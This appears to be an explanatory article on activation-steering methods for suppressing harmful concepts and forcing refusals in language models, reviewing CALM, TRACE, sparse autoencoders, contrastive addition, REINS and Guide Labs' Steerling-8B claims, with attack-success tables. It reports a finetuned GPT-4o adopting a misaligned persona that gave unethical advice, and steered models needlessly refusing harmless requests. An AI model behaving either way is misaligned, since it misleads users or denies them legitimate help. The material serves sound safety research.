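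Removing 20 harmful concepts from the base version of Llama 3 8B partly achieved this goal. The perplexity of harmful answers rose from 3.9 to 12.9, but that of harmless answers also doubled, from 5.3 to 10.6. The share of requests for which the harmful answer was more likely than the harmless one fell from 78% to 45%. In the instruction-tuned version, the same setting raised that share slightly, from 22% to 25%.

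Gemma 2 fared worse. Removing five or more concepts raised perplexity above 150 in all three versions for which Belo and colleagues report this comparison, which means the edit had severely damaged the model's ability to predict text. They suspect that their sample of about one million token activations was too small for reliable whitening.

Belo and colleagues also had a Llama 3.3 70B judge rate the models' generated text. They counted how often CALM produced more harmless answers than the original model across four datasets.

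| Model family | CALM better | Original better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Phi-3 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 | 5 | 7 |

These counts show which model did better but not by how much, so they can't be compared with a change in attack success rate (ASR). CALM beat ProFS, an earlier method that removes harmful directions without whitening, in only 17 of 32 comparisons.

The axes CALM found also do not always correspond to single concepts. Belo and colleagues named each axis by reading the ten answers most aligned with it. On one axis in Gemma 2 9B, positive values corresponded to identity theft and negative values to bomb-making. Setting this coordinate to zero suppresses both, but an operator who subtracted too much while trying to suppress identity theft could push the activation towards bomb-making.

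### TRACE: replacing a harmful pattern with a benign one

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary to assign each token's activation to a single concept. If that concept is harmful, it turns the activation towards a similar benign concept. Because it repeats the assignment at every token, it can respond when an answer becomes harmful partway through.

The dictionary, called a codebook, contains 800 vectors, each representing a recurring activation pattern. Garg and colleagues trained one codebook for each combination of model and dataset, using about 7,300 to 9,600 responses labelled safe or harmful. A small network adjusts each activation and assigns it to the nearest codebook vector. During training, a second network predicts the activation four layers later from the assigned vectors, so the codebook tends to keep information that the model uses. The training objective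 also discourages assigning activations from safe and harmful responses to the same vectors.

No person or language model decides which entries are harmful. TRACE counts the responses in which a concept appears, N, and the number of those labelled harmful, H. With r as the overall share of harmful responses, it estimates the concept's association with harm as

p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

and treats the concept as harmful if p is greater than r. Suppose 30% of all responses are harmful. A concept that appears in 20 responses, 15 of them harmful, has p = (15 + 3) / 30 = 0.6. One that appears in a single harmful response has p = (1 + 3) / 11 = 0.36, instead of the 1.0 that a simple proportion would give. The added terms keep a rare concept from receiving an extreme score by chance.

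Each harmful concept is then paired with the benign concept whose average activation is closest. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages:

Δ = μ_benign − μ_harmful

TRACE rotates the activation towards Δ without changing its length. The angle depends on a general strength setting λ and on a weight g, which is 1 for the most harmful concept and smaller for the others. For example, if the activation is at 90° to Δ, with λ = 0.5 and g = 0.8, the rotation is 0.5 × 0.8 × 90° = 36°. TRACE does not edit benign concepts.

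Garg and colleagues found that rotation reduced harmful answers from Qwen3-8B more than adding a multiple of Δ at any strength they tried, though weak addition preserved the text better. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* notes that rotation has improved steering on several benchmarks, but that earlier work did not establish whether this was because rotation keeps the activation's length exactly constant.

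The table shows how TRACE affected the attack success rate (ASR), as judged by a HarmBench classifier, on requests that originally drew harmful responses. The refusal column covers requests that originally drew safe responses. Garg and colleagues measured non-repetition on separate validation requests. It is the average share of three-word sequences in a steered response that are unique, and responses that fail basic checks score zero.

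| Model and dataset | ASR | Refusal after safe responses | Non-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 87.3% → 30.6% | 24.8% → 25.4% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 63.4% → 6.2% | 55.7% → 55.5% | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 85.4% → 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 76.6% → 11.0% | 84.8% → 85.6% | 0.53 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 84.1% → 43.5% | 23.3% → 23.4% | 0.54 |
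| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 79.5% → 24.9% | 50.2% → 51.4% | 0.48 |

Adding a refusal direction to the same models cut the attack success rate to zero, but it raised the refusal rate after safe responses to between 93% and 100%. TRACE left that rate almost unchanged. The safe responses include some that were already refusals, so this rate doesn't directly measure over-refusal.

TRACE also damaged some of the text. At half the default strength, non-repetition was between 0.73 and 0.93, well above the values in the table. Three of the six settings missed at least one of Garg and colleagues' chosen quality limits. In one of them, InternLM3 on WildGuard, 26 of 200 safe responses newly failed a basic quality check. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the degraded text may account for part of the fall in ASR.

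The concepts in the codebook start without names, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was used afterwards to label those in the codebook for Qwen3-8B and WildGuard. It read 25 excerpts for each concept and described what they had in common, doing this three times with different samples. Of the 796 concepts common enough to test, 422 received a name on which at least two descriptions agreed, and 32 of those 422 also received an agreed label of harmful.

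People need concept names to understand an edit, although steering works without them. Both the original concept and its replacement had names in only 7.9% of edits. Among the edits with agreed harmful and benign labels, the most common edit replaced instructions for cyberattacks with a refusal of an information request. The nearest harmless pattern is sometimes a refusal, so suppression and response steering sometimes overlap.

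### Sparse autoencoders as a ready-made dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also produces a dictionary of directions, but learns it without a list of words or labelled responses. It has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and the decoder adds the features' directions back together:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant vector. Training rewards the SAE for making ĥ close to the original activation h while using few features at a time. Once trained, it calculates all the strengths in one pass instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each activation, as PaCE does. Researchers have published SAEs for several open models, so a developer may not need to train one.

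Suppressing a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activation, h' = h − fᵢdᵢ. Suppose h = (2.7, 0.9) and the SAE reconstructs it as 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), where d₁ is the direction for explosives, d₂ is the direction for mining, and the constant term is zero. The reconstruction misses (0.1, 0.1). Subtracting 2d₁ from the original activation gives (0.7, 0.9), which keeps both the mining feature and the part the reconstruction missed. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, (0.6, 0.8), would discard the missed part.

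SAE features have numbers instead of names, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what those passages have in common. A label based on the strongest examples can miss text that activates the feature more weakly but more often. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Different teams studying the same model have produced different sets of features.

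Labels are therefore convenient for finding candidate features but weak evidence for choosing among them. Developers can instead compare how active each feature is during harmful and harmless responses. As with a difference of means, this may pick out some features that reflect subject or style instead of harm. Developers can test a candidate by changing its activation and checking whether the output changes as intended.

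In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers finetuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. The model then also gave unethical advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting bank robbery as a way to get money quickly. The researchers looked for SAE features that were more active in misaligned models and found a set that appeared to represent a misaligned persona. Steering towards one of these features increased the misaligned behaviour, and steering away from it reduced it. These results are much better evidence of the feature's role than a label would be, but they concern a general tendency rather than a particular harmful subject.

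Recent work on neurons has reopened the question of whether a separate dictionary is necessary. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, whose preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles, which fits the CALM axis with identity theft at one end and bomb-making at the other. thezvi considers the work important but some of the claims around it overstated. Even if the estimate holds, many neurons might each help represent explosives, so developers would still have to find all of them.

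### Does a direction really stand for a concept?

All of these methods rely to some degree on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Chris Olah of Anthropic breaks it down into two claims: that a model represents a stronger presence of a concept with a larger amount of its direction, and that it represents a combination of concepts as the sum of their directions.

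*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to the assumptions that adding more of a vector produces more of the same behaviour and that adding two vectors combines their behaviours. Hewitt used gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used in finetuning, to learn a single vector v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he learned two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

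Defenders of the hypothesis might object that optimisation can find strange vectors that a model would never use by itself. Hewitt answers that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and that optimised vectors often steer better than averages. He accepts that someone might define a "natural" direction precisely in a way that excludes his examples, and that some directions may behave linearly.

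His experiments undermine the common inference that a direction must represent a behavior if adding it produces that behavior. They do not show that the directions found by PaCE, CALM or an SAE change meaning depending on how strongly they are applied. Any measured fall in harmful answers also remains valid, however the model's concepts work.

The objection probably applies most to PaCE, which depends on both of Olah's claims because it treats each coefficient as an amount of a concept and subtracts up to 50 directions at once. TRACE depends on them less for detection, because it assigns activations to the nearest pattern instead of measuring an amount along a direction. But its edits still move activations along a direction, and the same strength might affect different activations differently.

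Developers can answer the objection by testing the edit they intend to use. If they plan to suppress 50 concepts at once, they need to test all 50 together, because the combined edit may behave differently from each one alone. They also need to test several strengths around the one they will use, as well as that strength itself, since the same direction may have a different effect at another strength. Comparing the result with random changes of the same size would show whether the chosen direction matters, or whether any change that large would have stopped the harmful answers.

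Garg and colleagues tested TRACE at four strengths. ASR fell with each increase in all six settings, but other effects were less regular. A developer who measured only ASR would have missed them. For Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard, non-repetition fell from 0.75 to 0.39 at the second strength and then rose to 0.57 at the fourth, while a separate measure of text quality kept getting worse.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors often degrade a model's performance substantially, and that many studies don't measure this or underestimate it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking perplexity on high-quality text. For concept suppression, it is especially useful to also test harmless requests about the suppressed subject, because a model whose concept of explosives has been suppressed may do well on general benchmarks but fail to explain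 how a quarry works.

Behavioral tests can show what an edit does on the requests tested, but they can't prove that a direction represents the concept it is named after. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavior alone does not determine a unique steering vector. Two directions may have the same effect on every test request but different effects on others, so the model's performance on requests unlike those tested remains uncertain.

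## How can the activation pattern of a refusal be copied into another response?

Response steering determines what a model writes instead of a harmful answer, whereas suppressing the concept of explosives only makes the model less likely to write about them. Guide Labs describes extracting the "concept profile" of the response "I cannot help with that" and overriding a harmful prompt's activations with it.

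In the company's example, someone asks which household materials could make an explosive device. Without steering, Steerling-8B replies with a muddled list that includes clothespins and bottle caps. With steering, it replies "I can not help with that," although the target sentence spells "cannot" as one word. Unless the difference is a typing error, the model generated its own wording under the influence of the copied pattern rather than reproducing the target token by token.

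### What Guide Labs has and hasn't published

Steerling-8B writes each final activation as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The simplest version of the method would run the model on the refusal, record the concept intensities k* and u*, and put them in place of the ones from the harmful request:

h' = Σ kᵢ*Kᵢ + Σ uⱼ*Uⱼ + ε

Suppose the concept "explosives" has an intensity of 0.9 in the harmful answer and 0 in the refusal, while a concept common in apologies has an intensity of 0.1 in the harmful answer and 0.8 in the refusal. Copying the refusal's whole activation pattern into the harmful answer raises the apology concept to 0.8 and lowers "explosives" to 0, so it also suppresses every other concept absent from the refusal.

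This formula is a guess at the procedure. Guide Labs does not say in its post whether the override covers every concept or only some, whether it keeps the old residual, how strong it is, how long it lasts or which positions it affects.

The post describes overriding the prompt's activations, but the concept module comes after the last layer, so a change there affects only the logits at the same position. The override can change the answer only if it is applied at the positions the model is still filling in or in earlier layers.

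A refusal such as "I cannot help with that" is also only a handful of tokens long, while Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64. Copying the profile position by position would leave most of the block undetermined, and applying its average everywhere would push every position towards the same few words. Guide Labs must have found some way around this, but until it publishes the settings, nobody else can reproduce the method or work out how much it contributed to the reported fall in harmful answers from 80% to 29%.

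### Replacing activations outright

Researchers have published several related methods in more detail. The most drastic is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run of the model:

h' = h*

If the refusal activation h* is (0, 4), patching replaces both (3, 1) and (7, 2) with (0, 4), erasing whatever each activation held about its original request. Later layers can still recover some of that information from unpatched positions, because attention carries information between tokens.

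Patching is mainly a diagnostic tool. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes how researchers use it to locate the activations that matter most to an output. They can patch a single neuron as easily as a whole activation, and the replacement can be an average over many runs:

âₙ = (1/N) Σ aₙ(x)

where aₙ(x) is the activity of neuron n on request x, and N is the number of requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses an average over safe requests to test which neurons contribute to refusal. It avoids setting neurons to zero because this can put the model in a state it never normally enters and cause effects unrelated to safety. A pattern recorded from real refusals carries less of that risk, though it may still clash with the rest of a harmful conversation.

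*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) comes closest to copying refusals into a base model. Its method, dynamic activation patching, uses two models and repeats three steps for every token:

1. Run a safety-trained model on the text so far and record the activity of chosen neurons.
2. Run the base model on the same text, with those neurons set to the recorded values.
3. Add the base model's next token to the text.

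Here the copied pattern depends on the request. For a harmless request, the safety-trained model would normally supply the pattern of an ordinary answer, so the method should need no separate test for harm. But it requires a second model already finetuned to refuse, so it cannot replace finetuning.

### Adding the difference between refusing and complying

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) changes less of the activation. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs from multiple-choice questions in which one option refuses and the other complies. Both members of a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter:

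v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, refusing answer) − h(question, complying answer)]

Both sides of the comparison use the same question, so its subject largely cancels out. This avoids much of the trouble with comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

Panickssery and colleagues added a multiple of the vector v at every position after the prompt. On 50 test questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing option an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multiples made the model's free-form text worse. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied the method to models of up to 70 billion parameters, adding the vector at every token position.

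The result of addition depends on where the activation started. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed setting the refusal component to a fixed level instead. Write r⁺ for the average activation when the model refuses, r⁻ for the average when it complies, and r for the difference r⁺ − r⁻. Their method, affine concept editing, is

h' = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

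where proj means the part of a vector that lies along r. The first subtraction removes the existing refusal component, the next term restores the level typical of compliance, and α then sets how far to move towards refusal. Suppose r⁺ is (2, 5) and r⁻ is (2, 1), which makes r equal to (0, 4). The table applies three methods to two activations, with a strength of 1.

| Method | Result from (3, 2) | Result from (3, 4) |
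|---|---|---|
| Patching in the average refusal | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Adding the difference | (3, 6) | (3, 8) |
| Affine concept editing | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |

Patching also overwrites the first entry, which is unrelated to refusal. Addition keeps that entry but leaves the two activations with different levels of refusal. Affine editing keeps the entry and gives both activations the level of an average refusal.

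The formula also shows why zero can be a poor choice for "no refusal". Plain removal would take (3, 2) to (3, 0), below the level of 1 that is typical of compliance. Marshall and colleagues found that plain removal made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce gibberish, while its output stayed coherent under affine editing with α = 0.

They tested the method on ten models and found that it controlled refusal well but imperfectly. On Llama 3 8B, it worked best with α at −0.5 or 1.5, slightly beyond the values that represent full compliance and full refusal in the formula. The method also affected responses regardless of what was requested. With α at 1, the model refused a harmless request to list five things to keep in mind when considering a career change.

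### Optimising a vector towards refusals

Averages are easy to compute but may not be the best way to produce a response. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a steering vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

They first looked for the features that best separated examples of the wanted behavior from examples of its opposite. They kept the 128 whose averages differed most relative to the variation within each group, trained 50 simple classifiers on them, and used the classifiers' averaged weights to narrow the set further. The steering vector v can change only the features that remain. Training then minimises

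‖z' − μ⁺‖² − ‖z' − μ⁻‖² + L + β‖v‖₁

where z' is the list of feature strengths after adding v, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages for wanted and unwanted examples, L penalises unnatural text, and the last term discourages large changes.

Multiplying out the first two terms cancels the squares of z' and leaves −2z'·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus a constant. On their own, these terms would push the activation ever further along the difference of means, the same kind of direction that CAA uses. The method adds the choice of features and the penalties that limit the push.

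He and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness, but not on refusal. It had the highest success rate of five steering methods on every task and model. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it changed the sentiment of 63.2% of outputs, compared with 45.6% for CAA.

A later study adapted the method to refusal under the name SAE-SSV*. It used a small set of fixed refusal texts as the wanted examples and the model's own harmful answers as the unwanted ones. This is probably the closest published test of using optimisation to steer a model towards a stock refusal, and the results were poor.

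### REINS: weakening the harmful answer and strengthening the refusal

That study was *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used SAE-SSV* as a baseline for its own method. The method combines concept suppression with response steering, as Guide Labs does, but it works on ordinary models and its settings are public. Ding and colleagues trained an SAE for every layer of two small base models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and Qwen3.5-2B-Base.

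REINS chooses which features to suppress separately for each request. It lets the model begin its normal answer, takes the opening sentence or at most 32 tokens, and keeps the meaningful words that also occur in the request. It scores each SAE feature by multiplying the feature's strength by its gradient, which measures how much a small increase in the feature would raise the log probability of those words. After adjusting the scores to favour later layers and protect features linked to refusal or formatting, REINS picks the 12 highest-scoring features in the 4B model. It discards the draft opening before the model writes the real answer.

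The features to strengthen are the same for every request. Ding and colleagues paired four instructions to refuse with four fixed refusals, making 16 examples, and averaged each feature over the refusal tokens. They compared this average with the feature's averages on neutral answers and on harmful answers:

Δ = μ_refusal − max(μ_neutral, μ_harmful)

A feature's Δ is its average activation on refusals minus the larger of its averages on neutral and harmful answers. A feature that averages 0.9 on refusals, 0.2 on neutral answers and 0.5 on harmful ones has a Δ of 0.4. Subtracting the larger average screens out features that are active in any helpful-sounding reply. In the 4B model, only two refusal features passed the selection.

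While the model writes its answer, REINS changes each feature strength z as follows:

- harmful features: z' = 0, at every token
- refusal features: z' = z + 5.5Δ, for the first eight tokens only
- all other features: z' = z

The main test used GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests that Ding and colleagues embedded in plausible tasks or roles. They tuned the methods on 600 of the requests and tested them on the other 300. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as harmful responses, explicit refusals, other safe responses or collapsed text, which includes empty, repetitive and incoherent output. CorrSteer-A, another baseline, adds features that were more active when the unsteered model refused. The table gives results for the 4B model.

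| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Zeroing random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| SAE-SSV* | 78.4% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

The unsteered rate is so high partly because Ding and colleagues revised the requests until this model tended to answer them, so the drop under REINS is more informative. Two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 25.3% and 20.0% of the REINS answers harmful, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

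REINS worked less well on the smaller models. Harmful responses from Qwen3.5-2B-Base fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but only 43.9% of its answers were refusals and 12.8% had collapsed. For Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model, harmful responses fell from 82.0% to 51.7% and refusals rose from 3.0% to 21.3%.

The unsteered 4B model gave harmful responses to about half the requests on three public benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. REINS cut this rate below 7% on each, refused more than 70% of requests, and produced collapsed text in no more than 5.6% of responses. CorrSteer-A had a harmful response rate of 0% on AdvBench, but only because all of its output had collapsed. SAE-SSV* had a rate of 19.6% on HarmBench, but 43.9% of its answers had collapsed and only 6.5% were refusals. It did much better on AdvBench, where it refused 60.1% of requests.

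REINS keeps its refusals readable, but applying it to every request makes the model's other writing much worse. The 4B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fell modestly, from 50.0% to 45.4%, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates free-form answers, fell from 7.25 to 3.15. Some of that loss may come from needless refusals, since REINS refused 22.3% of harmless requests closely matched to the harmful ones, compared with 3.7% without steering. A version that steers only when a test on the prompt indicates harm avoided nearly all of these losses.

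### Copying and suppression do different jobs

Ding and colleagues also tested the two halves of REINS separately. Suppression alone reduced harmful answers, but many of the new answers were safe text without a refusal. Strengthening refusal alone produced more refusals but still left many harmful answers. Reducing harmful answers and producing refusals seem to need separate treatment, at least in these models.

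Suppression specifies what the model should not express but leaves open what it writes instead. A model that can't write about explosives might discuss quarry safety, change the subject or become incoherent. Its response is therefore hard to predict, though suppression may not harm its responses to unrelated requests.

Copying a refusal makes the outcome predictable and therefore easier to check. It also turns any request into a refusal, so an operator needs a trigger to control when it is applied. The refusal may be a stock sentence that ignores what the person asked. This is a particular weakness for requests about self-harm, where offering support is better than replying "I cannot help with that". An operator could copy a supportive reply instead, but would then need a different target for each kind of request.

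If a trigger already identifies harmful requests reliably and the desired response is always the same sentence, it is simpler for ordinary software to return that sentence without running the model. Steering towards refusal is more useful when it leaves enough of the original activation for the model to explain its refusal or offer something safe. Adding a direction or fixing one component can do this in principle, but replacing the whole concept profile probably makes it difficult.

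### Is a refusing opening enough?

Although each token influences the ones that follow, steering only the opening of a refusal may not reliably lead the model to finish it unaided. The evidence comes from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, in which Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave it 110 requests from HarmBench, estimated how likely each answer was to open with a refusal, and checked whether harmful content followed.

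| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Went on to harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Even when the model was almost certain to begin by refusing, it usually gave harmful content later in the same answer.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Tian and colleagues added safety training to the harmful finetuning of five models, covering either only the first token of a refusal or the whole refusal. Both versions also kept the model's first-token probabilities close to those of the original. The average attack success rate (ASR) across three benchmarks was 95.1% without protection, 61.7% with training on the first token alone, and 23.1% with training on the full refusal.

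Neither experiment steered only the opening of a response, so applying their results to steering is an inference. They suggest that copying a refusal's activation pattern into the first few tokens could produce "I cannot help with that" followed by the harmful instructions. The risk may be lower in a model that has not been trained on harmful answers, because that training could have taught Tian and colleagues' model to continue after refusing. A base model, however, has not been trained to stop after it refuses.

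Steerling-8B complicates the comparison because it doesn't write from left to right. A copied refusal could fill a few positions in a block while the model puts other text in the rest. In Guide Labs' example, the answer ended after the refusal, but one selected example can't show how often answers end there.

REINS partly solves this problem. It strengthens refusal for only eight tokens but suppresses the harmful features until the answer ends, so the model should be less likely to return to harmful content when the strengthening stops. Some answers still turned harmful. Ding and colleagues found that refusals followed by substantive harmful content were one of the two typical kinds of case on which their three judges disagreed.

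An operator could also keep steering towards refusal throughout the answer, though this may make it less readable, or end the answer as soon as the refusal is complete. Either way, they need a judge that evaluates the whole answer rather than only matching refusal phrases.

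## What did the Steerling-8B comparison with finetuning find?

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, it claimed that controlling concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples. A month later, on 19 March 2026, it published the first numbers for that claim, from a test on harmful requests that it called an initial evaluation.

Guide Labs sampled prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset, in categories including weapons and explosives, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. It then compared the attack success rate (ASR) in three conditions.

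| Condition | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Steerling-8B, base | 80% |
| Concept control | Steerling-8B, base | 29% |
| Finetuning on 10,000 corrective examples | LLaMA-8B, base | Shown only in a chart |

The company concludes that concept control had a larger effect than finetuning on 10,000 examples. It also makes a different claim, that finetuning would need thousands of examples to match this result. If 10,000 examples fell short, the test gives no evidence of how many would be enough.

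It is also unclear whether the 29% came from one combined method or from two separate ones. Guide Labs labels the condition "suppression + steering", which suggests one combined procedure, but the chart's caption credits "both concept steering approaches" with the fall from 80% to 29%, as if each had achieved it alone. The combined reading is more plausible because two different methods would be unlikely to reach exactly the same rate. However, the explosives example in the post used only the copied refusal.

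### What the WildGuard prompts are

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset to train and test a classifier that detects harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. The training set has 86,759 items. The test set began as 1,725 prompt-response pairs, each annotated by three people.

GPT-4 wrote many of the harmful prompts from lists of narrow topics. Rao and colleagues then turned some of them into jailbreaks by combining two to seven tactics taken from real conversations. They also had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to strike a match safely.

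The dataset sorts harmful prompts into 13 subcategories, none of which shares a name with a category in Guide Labs' test. Questions about explosives, for example, might come under "violence and physical harm" or "fraud and assisting illegal activities". Guide Labs must therefore have selected or sorted the prompts itself, and another team can't reconstruct the sample without the company's list. Guide Labs also doesn't say whether it used the training or test part of the dataset, or whether the prompts included jailbreaks.

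How large the sample could be depends on whether the prompts came from the test part or the training part of the dataset. The test part has only 40 entries on violence and physical harm and 47 on mental health crises, while the training part has thousands of prompts on these subjects.

People often disagree about what counts as harmful, even with written instructions. Rao and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether a response was. ASR counts harmful responses, so any measured rate depends partly on the judge's threshold for harm, which varies between people.

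Guide Labs doesn't name its judge, and the choice can greatly affect the results. Rao and colleagues compared judges by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. At recognising refusals, a list of key phrases scored 66.3 and GPT-4 scored 92.4, but GPT-4 scored only 77.3 at recognising harmful responses. A phrase list could also miss Steerling-8B's refusals, because the one in the published example was "I can not help with that", which a search for "I cannot" wouldn't match.

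### Two methods on two models

Guide Labs steered Steerling-8B but finetuned LLaMA-8B, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the difference between the models. The company gives no ASR for LLaMA before finetuning, so readers can't calculate how much finetuning changed it.

Finetuning could have had a larger effect than steering and still have ended with the higher ASR. Steering lowered Steerling-8B's ASR from 80% to 29%, removing 64% of its harmful answers. If the finetuned LLaMA gave harmful answers to 32% of the prompts, finetuning would have removed 47% of LLaMA's harmful answers from a starting rate of 60%, or 66% from a starting rate of 95%.

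The two models also differ in ability. Guide Labs doesn't specify which LLaMA-8B it used. If it was LLaMA3 8B, its training used about 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B's, according to an estimate by Madsen and colleagues, and it scores 65.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 46.4% for Steerling-8B. A more capable model writes harmful instructions that are more likely to work, and a judge may count them as harmful more often. A weaker model can therefore look safer just because its harmful answers are less useful, as with Steerling-8B's muddled answer about explosives.

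How well finetuning works also depends on the examples and the training settings, and poorly chosen examples could make it much less effective. Guide Labs doesn't describe what the 10,000 corrective examples contained, whether they covered the same kinds of harm as the test, or how it trained on them.

Steering may have had another advantage if Guide Labs chose which concepts to suppress using the same prompts it later scored, because finetuning may not have been adjusted to those prompts. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by testing REINS on requests they had not used to tune it.

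The fix itself used no finetuning, but it depended on how the model had been trained. Guide Labs had labelled 11 billion passages with concepts to train Steerling-8B. The version released in February had seen 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the figure Madsen and colleagues give for the model after mid-training. If Guide Labs used that version in March, the model had already been trained to respond to injected concepts. The company avoided collecting examples of refusals, but only after a much larger labelling effort that an ordinary model doesn't need.

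### How precise are the two rates?

Guide Labs gives no number of prompts and no margin of error. The Wilson method estimates a 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n prompts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. The table applies it to the two published rates at three possible sample sizes.

| Prompts | Interval for 80% | Interval for 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71–87% | 21–39% |
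| 500 | 76–83% | 25–33% |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 26–32% |

The fall from 80% to 29% is too large to be due to chance, even if Guide Labs used only 30 prompts. The claim about finetuning is less certain because it depends more on the number of prompts. At rates near 30%, two conditions would have to differ by about 13 percentage points with 100 prompts each, or about 4 points with 1,000 each, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both models on the same prompts could lower these thresholds somewhat.

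The intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were drawn, not for mistakes by the judge or the possibility that Guide Labs' way of selecting prompts happened to favor one method.

### What the remaining 29% suggests

If steering never made a safe answer harmful, it left about 36% of the originally harmful answers harmful (29 out of every 80), which is a lot for a method meant to impose a refusal. Refusing every prompt would give an ASR of zero, so the copied pattern evidently did not determine the whole answer.

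Guide Labs has published no analysis of the failures, which could have several causes. The company may have kept the steering weak to preserve the quality of the text, or the model may have refused and then answered anyway. The unnamed concepts or the residual may have carried harmful content that the edit didn't affect. If the company steered only when it detected a harmful request, the detector may have missed some. Each cause would need a different fix.

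The other 71% is just as hard to interpret. It could be mostly clear refusals, or it could include a lot of unrelated or broken text. Both are possible in a base model. In Ding and colleagues' tests, REINS left a similar share of answers harmful and mostly produced readable refusals, while CorrSteer-A turned a fifth of the answers into unusable text.

Steerling-8B had received no refusal training before the test, so steering could improve it a lot. A fall of 51 points is impossible in a chat model that already answers only 5% of harmful requests. The result therefore applies to base models, and its size is a poor guide to how much steering would help a model that already refuses most such requests.

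Guide Labs does not report over-refusal or any measure of general ability for the steered model. It could have measured over-refusal on the 945 harmless entries in the test set of WildGuard, the dataset it was already using. The company acknowledges that it focused on safety rather than broader capabilities, that the method depends on the quality of the concepts, and that it has "only begun to stress-test its reliability".

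### Has anyone repeated the test?

Guide Labs has continued to promote concept suppression without publishing a second measurement. In June 2026, it launched Clarity, a chat platform that runs an instruction-finetuned version of Steerling-8B and lets users amplify or suppress concepts. The company advertises suppression as a way to align a product without training. It gives one selected example, without a success rate, in which the model described a computer scientist as a man until the operator suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns".

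The company announced a technical report on 11 June. Its chapters on steering and model evaluation measure how well the model expresses an added concept, but they don't repeat the test and contain no ASR for harmful requests.

The nearest outside test is in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases and messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognised 51 of the 144. For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and set their intensities to several values, including zero. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen concepts. The table covers the 132 hazards written by a physician.

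| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the hazard | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

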